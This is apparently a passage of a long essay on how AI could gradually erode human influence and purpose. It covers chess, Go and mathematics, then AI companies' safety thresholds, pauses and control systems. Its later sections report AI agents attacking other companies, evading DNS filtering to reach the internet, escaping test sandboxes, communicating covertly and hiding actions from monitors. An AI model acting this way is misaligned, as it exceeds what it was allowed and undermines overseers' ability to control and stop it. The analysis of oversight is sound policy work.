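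The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure human influence on a single scale. The tipping point also depends on the assumption that people find it harder to win influence back when they have almost none. Without that assumption, the tipping point could disappear, because people could recover from any loss once the pressure eased. But the assumption is hard to doubt, since people with so little influence can't strike, withhold taxes or rely on soldiers to disobey. Adding resistance therefore gives the gradual scenarios a turning point rather than making them smoother, because resistance can hold the losses steady for years and then fail.

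People could lose influence without any single invention or decision causing it, but a gradual loss can still have turning points, which are harder to notice. Countries, and groups within them, could reach theirs at different times. Loan officers might lose their bargaining power twenty years before nurses do, and voters in a country that taxes profits well might stay influential for longer than voters in neighbouring countries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how far elections still change what governments do. In the toy model, people who began to measure their influence only once it was falling fast would already have passed the point of no return.

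## When would people lose their sense of purpose?

Purpose is harder to measure than influence, because it depends on how people see their own lives. Outsiders can at least try to measure people's influence from the records that elections and company decisions leave.

When AI would take away people's sense of purpose depends on where they get it. If they get it only from being the best at something, they lose it as soon as a machine beats them. If they get it only from being needed, they lose it when nobody would miss their work. If they get it only from having a say in what happens, they could lose it while still employed, like the attendants in Luna's shop, or keep it for decades after they stop working.

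### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have lived with a superior machine for longer than almost anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years a person working with a program could still beat the program alone. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalls a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The advantage of adding a person to a program gradually disappeared during the 2010s, though no single match marked its end. Today a person who overrules a top program will usually make its play worse, so chess has reached what Cotra calls supremacy.

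People kept playing chess after machines became better at it. Chess.com, the largest chess site, counted 100 million registered members in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. Accounts overstate the number of players, and much of the boom came from the pandemic and a television series, *The Queen's Gambit*. But this growth could hardly have happened if people had to be better than machines to enjoy the game. Players also get angry when an opponent secretly uses a program, which suggests that they value the contest with another person.

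Chess ratings help explain why most players lost so little. A player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half. A club player rated 1,500 who faced the best human in the world, at about 2,800, would score roughly one point in 1,800 games. The formula is unreliable for such large gaps, but the club player clearly had no hope of being the best before Deep Blue came along either.

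The best players have more to lose when AI surpasses them. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, four games to one. Lee retired in 2019 and gave AI as his reason, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the country's association of professional players, so AI may not have been his only reason.

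Most professional Go players kept playing after AI surpassed them. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) cites a study of 5.8 million moves by professionals over 71 years, which found that their decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived and that they played more moves nobody had tried before. This doesn't show that they found the game as meaningful as before, and anyone who quit in despair would be missing from the later data. Still, if people had to be the best to have a sense of purpose, nearly everyone would have lacked it long before computers existed.

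### What unemployment takes away

The best-known study of people who were no longer needed comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes people who had almost unlimited free time but did less than when they had jobs. Loans from the village library fell by about half in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men lost track of their days and dawdled in the street. Women's days stayed more structured because they still had households to run, but many wanted to go back to the mill.

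Most of these families were also very poor, so it is hard to tell whether they suffered from lack of work or lack of money. Money evidently mattered a great deal. The researchers found that families who had kept their spirits up had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult, while the most apathetic families had 19.

An experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh helps separate the effect of work from the effect of income. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) gave some refugees paid work and others the same money without work. The workers' wellbeing improved far more, and two-thirds of them were willing to keep working for a while without pay. People in a refugee camp have few other ways to fill a day, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

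*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) found that unemployed people in Germany became markedly more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although they were no more useful than before. The paper attributes this to society expecting a 60-year-old without a job to look for one, but not expecting the same of a pensioner. Retirement in general doesn't seem to make people miserable. *Does retirement trigger depressive symptoms?*, a review by Odone, Gianfredi and colleagues (2021), found that retired people had a nearly 20 percent lower risk of depressive symptoms, though people who retire by choice may have been happier to begin with.

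Unemployment hurts partly because other people still have jobs. If AI made everyone redundant in the same year, much of the shame would probably disappear, and taxes on profits could replace lost wages. People would still have to find new sources of routine, company and shared effort, but pensioners manage this. The worst time might therefore come earlier, when a third of people have lost their work and the rest still expect everyone to have a job.

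That time may also never come. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Niet minder maar meer accountants door AI* (2026) relays the economist Alex Imas's argument that people will spend more on human contact as they get richer, for example on therapists, private tutors and doctors who make house calls. There are more baristas than there used to be, even though anyone can make decent coffee at home with a machine. Such demand would keep people needed because they are human, however good the machines get. But it depends on customers having money of their own, and such work won't suit someone who became an engineer to avoid talking to customers.

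People can also swap one working identity for another. The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* describes an experienced software engineer who now calls himself an AI manager, because he prompts one agent to write code and another to test it. He seemed proud of his new role, although the article argues that a cheque can replace a salary but not the identity that came with the work. That may still be true of many people.

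### 722 manuscripts in one night

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. Some were wrong, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three the next day and revised 14 others. But many mathematicians learned overnight that the problem they were working on had been solved.

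Their reactions show they had lost different things. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who holds a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, cried so hard that he woke his daughter, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, a problem in algebra. He compared himself to an archaeologist slowly uncovering a dinosaur skeleton when a trillion-dollar company blows up the site, hands over the bones and drives away. Tasmin Chu, who is early in her career, said she was grieving for the years of quiet thinking she had expected to spend on her problem, not for the answer.

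In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Nicholas Williams writes that mathematicians will still have to understand the results and decide what to conjecture next, but the change is sad for people who like solving problems. Roman Sauer, who was stunned to find one of his own favourite tricks in two of the solutions, thinks mathematicians would be foolish to limit themselves to whatever still looks uniquely human, because there will be less and less of it. Henry Bradford worries most about beginners, who need years of training before they can contribute anything and may no longer see a reason to start.

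The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had been trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages she sent him about an AI model's proof. She found it almost impossible to read without AI help and full of "alien craziness", but thought there might be a more natural proof. She could imagine a future that would be heavenly for mathematicians with creative ideas, because AI would help them check and develop those ideas.

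These people wrote within days of a shock, and those who felt strongly were probably the most likely to write. Nobody knows how they will feel in a year.

Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, is calmer. He admits that AI is already better than he is at almost everything he does, but in Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?* he compares mathematics to chess, which people still play and enjoy. The comparison works for amateurs but less well for researchers, because every game of chess starts afresh, while nobody can be the first to prove a theorem that AI has already proved. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, makes a similar point in the Daily Maverick article when he says that one cannot unhear a spoiler.

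Understanding is harder to use up. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes as his motto the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding rather than theorems by themselves. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, written three weeks before the release, argues that people could understand more than ever even if machines produced most of the results, though he thinks human understanding could stall if universities fail to adapt. That is a real danger, since universities have mostly hired people for proving new theorems. People could easily go on devoting their lives to mathematics while fewer of them earn a living from it.

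Many mathematicians also objected that they had not been consulted. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complains that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and notes that OpenAI's own advisers had told AI companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson rejects this complaint because anyone may solve open problems and the public has no interest in keeping them unsolved. He is right about that, but the timing of the release is still open to criticism. Henry Wilton, writing on Proofs and Prompts, calls the release a tsunami that left mathematicians no time to prepare. OpenAI could have given them that time and still solved just as many problems.

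The Intrinsic Perspective's *On the day the Riemann hypothesis fell to AI* describes how its writer stopped giving his five-year-old son a daily maths lesson after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a still-unverified AI proof of the hypothesis in November. One reader replied that this was like giving up swimming because submarines exist. The reader has the better argument, since the boy was learning arithmetic, which machines could already do before his father was born.

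### If nothing needs doing

Several philosophers have asked what people would do if machines could do everything. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. Suits thinks that in a utopia where every need is met, only games would be left. Someone who liked carpentry could still build a house, and someone who liked science could rediscover a law of nature without looking up the answer, but both would be playing games.

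Suits raises the most serious objection in his own book. He imagines people realising that everything they do is only a game and deciding that such lives are hardly worth living. Zaremsky could close the file and go on digging for his dinosaur, but he would know that the skeleton was already in the museum, and people can't choose to believe that what they do matters.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them and would be glad to see them go. He worries more that machines will take over science and other serious projects, so that people become passive and their efforts no longer affect anything important. His preferred answer is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and invented worlds. Unlike a machine that merely feeds people pleasant experiences, this utopia would involve real skill, friendships and moral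 choices, though the stakes would be low.

But somebody has to keep the virtual world running. If its inhabitants have given up their influence outside it, they can't do much when whoever controls the machines wants the electricity for something else.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom goes beyond the loss of jobs, which would still leave people with hobbies, children and exercise. He imagines technology so advanced that these lose their practical point too, because a pill keeps people fit and a robot brings up children better than their parents do. He still finds several things worth having, including pleasure, rich experience and activities that people do for their own sake. People could also give themselves or one another artificial goals. Some real purposes would survive because they depend on a particular person doing something, as when a woman wants her brother, rather than a better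 singer, to sing at her wedding.

This last answer is the most convincing, but the wedding example also shows its weakness. The brother has a purpose only because someone wants him there. Today, a shy man with no family can be useful to hundreds of strangers by driving a bus, whether or not they like him. In Bostrom's world, he would need someone to want him for himself. Some people would have more purposes of this kind than they could handle, and others would have none.

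### Would you press the button?

These books say little about who would be in charge. Ezra Klein starts with that question in his October 2026 New York Times essay, *Would You Press This Button?* He asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China so advanced that they could barely follow what happens at the frontier of science and industry. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy, wonderful entertainment and perhaps a life without work, but they could never take control back. He then presents the same choice with AI in place of China.

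Klein's father is a mathematician, and OpenAI's systems solved the two central problems of his field in an afternoon. He told his son that he was glad, for the first time, to be retired. Klein doubts that jobs will disappear, because people are good at finding things to do. He worries more about a future in which people benefit from science that no human understands, since he thinks control and understanding go together. He also draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama to argue that people want recognition and struggle as well as comfort. He writes that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". According to Fakti.bg, he ends without a clear answer.

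Fondacaro, who works on law and psychology, replies that this is the view of people at the top. Most people have never understood the science they depend on, and people they will never meet have always made the big decisions about their lives. For them, he writes, this is ordinary life rather than a looming dystopia. He thinks people's sense of having a say depends much more on whether their employer, their doctor and their local institutions listen to them. Society controls MRI scanners through licences, regulation and lawsuits, and hardly any patient needs to know how they work.

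That is a good answer for patients, but a regulator can license scanners because it can hire people who understand them. If nobody understood AI systems, the regulator would have to ask one whether another was safe. Klein probably goes too far in saying that each person needs to understand the frontier to have a say, though somebody probably does.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, published *The Silent Consensus* in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. In it, he describes a belief that he finds common in San Francisco but seldom hears aloud. People there expect companies and governments to hand over their decisions to machines that make them better, until humans live in great comfort but no longer direct events, and any work they do is a kind of play-acting. Some of them welcome this and others are resigned to it. Ball says he despises this future, even if the machines turn out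 to be kind.

He argues that civilisation belongs to humans, and that they have a duty to take part in it, because they came "up out of the mud", discovered morality and law, and built the civilisation that the machines would be running. He doesn't argue that people are cleverer than machines or that machines lack real understanding, because he expects such arguments to fail. He adds that a citizen doesn't lose rights when a neighbour turns out to have better judgement, and sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that.

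The neighbour example shows only that people should keep the right to run their own lives, which a citizen of Luxembourg has without much influence over the world. Ball wants humans as a whole to remain in charge, and for that he relies on inheritance. Inheriting something is a good reason to own it, but it hardly justifies managing it badly if others would suffer. If the machines could cure a disease five years sooner, a parent whose child would otherwise die of it might reasonably press Klein's button. Ball also admits that it's difficult to describe how people would stay in charge alongside something far more intelligent, and it's hard to act on a refusal without an alternative.

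His instinct is still partly sound, because a kind machine that would give control back when asked would leave people with a say, even if they rarely used it. Klein's button takes that say away. People would also lose it if their company or country could no longer risk asking for control back. They would then have to trust the machines to stay kind forever, with no way to respond if they didn't.

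## Has anyone fixed thresholds in advance, and can people still stop?

People who would refuse to press Klein's button could decide in advance which developments should make them stop. Eric Schmidt's rule about unplugging agents that develop their own language is one informal threshold. The leading AI companies have written formal ones, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work.

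### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tie safety measures to what each company's models can do. All three companies have set thresholds for AI that does AI research.

| Threshold | Trigger | Who judges | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | An internal safety group advises, company leaders decide, a board committee oversees them | Stronger security |
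| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | As for High | No further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for this level |
| Anthropic | In version 2.1 (March 2025): AI can do all entry-level AI research, or dramatically speeds up scaling | Anthropic, with a procedure for outside review | In version 3.0 (February 2026): risk reports and a safety roadmap |
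| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Google's internal governance | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Google's internal governance | As for acceleration, with still stronger security |

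A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google doesn't require one for further development, so it could cross both its thresholds and keep building as long as it judged its security adequate.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before shows how much these thresholds differ. If AI had sped up Google's progress that much, Google would have reached its acceleration level, unless it decided that 1.9 times wasn't "substantially" faster. With the same speedup, OpenAI would still be far from its Critical threshold. OpenAI's example of reaching that threshold is going from its model o1 to the successor, o3, in four weeks instead of about 20. A speedup of 1.9 times would cut that to about ten and a half weeks.

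The speed test for Critical would also give a late warning. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would go through about three generations of models, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 pace, before meeting it. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator for this reason. The superhuman research agent is supposed to give an earlier warning, but OpenAI doesn't define it. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, makes this complaint and adds that self-improvement was the only tracked risk with no outside evaluators in GPT-5.5's safety report. It calls for independent bodies to decide when a company has crossed the threshold.

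OpenAI may already have reached High, judging by the survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer. But reaching High only requires the company to guard its models better. Google's arrangements have a similar weakness. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the latest version as an improvement, but says its governance section is thin and its outside accountability limited.

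### If a competitor won't stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

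There is a real argument for stopping only when well ahead, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so this condition can stop only one company at a time. It also limits how long that company can pause. A company that is four months ahead and wants to stay two months ahead can stop for two months, if its competitors keep going at the same speed.

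OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It has to announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind warns that some of its measures will do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. Like Critch's walker leaving the group, any of the three companies could stop without changing where the rest go.

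### Red lines and the law

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do these things. These red lines cover more of the candidates than the companies' research thresholds do. But the one on self-improvement depends on human approval, so a company could comply by having a manager sign whatever the AI proposed without careful review.

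The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent supporters, asked governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. It gave examples but left the choice of lines to the governments.

OpenAI proposed something weaker in September 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", and that the decision must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI wants shared measurements of progress towards self-improvement, and rules on human oversight that would trigger an immediate review. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), these would be technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore.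 OpenAI doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models, or as a compulsory test before release. It is hard to see how voters could make the choices OpenAI calls for if nobody they elect can refuse a model.

The European Union has gone further with Article 14 of its AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, overrule it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, so the law applies to the recruiter who sees five of 400 applications.

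However, Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors a person can miss before oversight counts as having failed. An employer could give the recruiter training, a manual and a stop button, and she might still approve everything. The law also treats credit scoring as high-risk, but only when the borrower is a person, so a bank could hand over decisions about lending to companies without coming under the oversight duty.

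The duty was originally going to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The delay to December 2027 is sixteen months, which is long compared with the twelve weeks in which experienced endoscopists lost measurable skill.

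### The changes nobody has set a limit for

OpenAI closely tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe and new, and whose harm would be either immediate or impossible to repair. It defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If every bank lost the ability to lend without AI, the harm might be impossible to repair, but OpenAI would have no reason to track that risk because nobody would die and profits might rise.

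OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 for failing these criteria, and argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions. That division of labour is reasonable, but it doesn't cover Kokotajlo's example of factions with powerful persuasion tools. Google has kept a harmful manipulation threshold, which it describes as exploratory.

The companies pay some attention to AI systems that act together or escape control. OpenAI is researching whether models could survive and copy themselves, resist being shut down, or collude with the AI systems that monitor them, but it has set no fixed thresholds for these abilities so far. Google has a lower-level threshold, which a model reaches when it is so good at avoiding oversight that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then assesses the risk periodically.

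OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control partly as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". That describes Alfour's hard point of no return. At his soft point, people could still shut the model down but wouldn't dare, so they would still be in control under OpenAI's definition.

None of these documents limits the share of a company's decisions that AI may make, or specifies what should happen if governments stop needing taxes on wages. They also set no threshold for chains of AI systems that prompt one another, or for the loss of purpose. AI companies are badly placed to set most of these limits, because they see only their own models. A statistics office could, for example, count how many loan officers banks still employ, and a bank regulator could set a minimum.

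### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI paused some uses of its models several times in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, describes one pause, in which staff lost access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't caught. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It assessed each job before letting it resume.

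Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's August announcement. The company had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

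Astra gave the Preparedness Framework its most serious test so far. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI decided it couldn't rule out that Astra met this threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements, so the rest could continue. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical. It began the release two days later with extra safeguards.

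The threshold therefore had some effect, but OpenAI also wrote the standard that Astra had to meet, and it was rewriting its framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some outsiders thought the threshold had already been crossed and OpenAI had missed it. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argues that if breaking out and attacking another company wasn't Critical, OpenAI should explain what would be. The same article acknowledges that the threshold might require a more serious kind of software flaw. A threshold is too vague if experts can't agree on whether a model crossed it even after the model attacked another company.

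Anthropic had its own incidents that summer, when its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic did this six months after dropping its pledge to pause, so a company can evidently pause work even when no pledge requires it.

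### Two and a half hours, then eleven days

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September. During a training exercise, an agent was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to ask an outside chatbot who the person was. The chatbot didn't identify the person and asked for more information, as Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) recounts.

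OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, because an automatic stop that staff expected didn't happen and nobody was sure what was going on. In August OpenAI had told its teams to pause any activity behind a serious security alert if they couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If that rule covered this run, staff should have stopped it about two hours sooner.

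OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it had teams of agents test its own defences, and gave them code and hints. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account. The agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI repaired the faults and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It accepts that future models may find other gaps.

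Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI restarted training, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified the fixes.

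The company also held back a finished model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays that GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of the company slowing down to meet its safety standards. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers may have waited only about a month for a new version.

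In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job gets an identity number and must have an approved safety case. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks whether the number is still valid. Cancelling the number cuts the job off from the model within 35 seconds, whatever the researcher's own program does. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to models.

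This switch is much better than the one OpenAI had in September, and a confused researcher would find it hard to bypass. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or the monitoring software orders a stop. Most of the two and a half hours in September passed after a person had started looking at the problem, so a faster switch helps only if people or the software also decide faster.

People increasingly rely on AI to tell them when to stop a model. OpenAI's monitoring software examines a model's activity as it produces each token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) cites one research project that used 10,000 agents, more than any person could follow. People could still stop such a project, but they could lose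 the ability to judge for themselves whether they should.

### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk publicly backed Amodei. But InfoCom reported later that month that the companies had not agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation. Only industry coordination and global cooperation would solve the problem of competitors who carry on, and nobody can achieve either alone.

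The American government did not impose a slowdown. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The same day Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). OpenAI was then partway through its eleven-day pause, which the government had not required.

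### What the pauses prove

On an optimistic reading, people can still stop, and a company can pause briefly and remain competitive. OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 percent of a year. In the earlier example of two competing firms, one that gave up 7 percent of its growth would grow about 72-fold while its rival grew 100-fold, and would still be a serious competitor. OpenAI also estimates that safety monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, and its stricter security has delayed research. Even so, the company released new models before and after the September pause.

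On a pessimistic reading, people stopped only briefly, and only when a company chose to. OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to stop, when the danger had passed and how much to tell everyone else. An American voter who wanted OpenAI to wait another month had no practical way to force it to. The pauses also mostly followed frightening incidents, and a slow loss of human influence may never produce one.

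Both readings are right, but about different people. OpenAI's leaders can clearly still stop OpenAI's research, so they haven't passed a point of no return on that decision. The public is in a much weaker position because it has to rely on the companies' goodwill or on governments that have so far declined to act or have postponed their rules.

These pauses were easy even for the companies, because they stopped research, testing and unreleased models while customers kept the services they already used. No hospital had to manage without its AI for eleven days, and no bank had to find loan officers to replace its AI. The pauses are therefore good evidence that AI systems can't yet prevent their developers from switching them off, but almost no evidence about whether a society that relied on AI would be willing to switch it off.

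Banks and hospitals could test on a small scale whether people can still stop using AI by switching off their AI systems for a planned week each year. They would need extra staff that week and would probably get less done. But a bank that couldn't operate without AI would find out while it still had experienced loan officers to train new ones.
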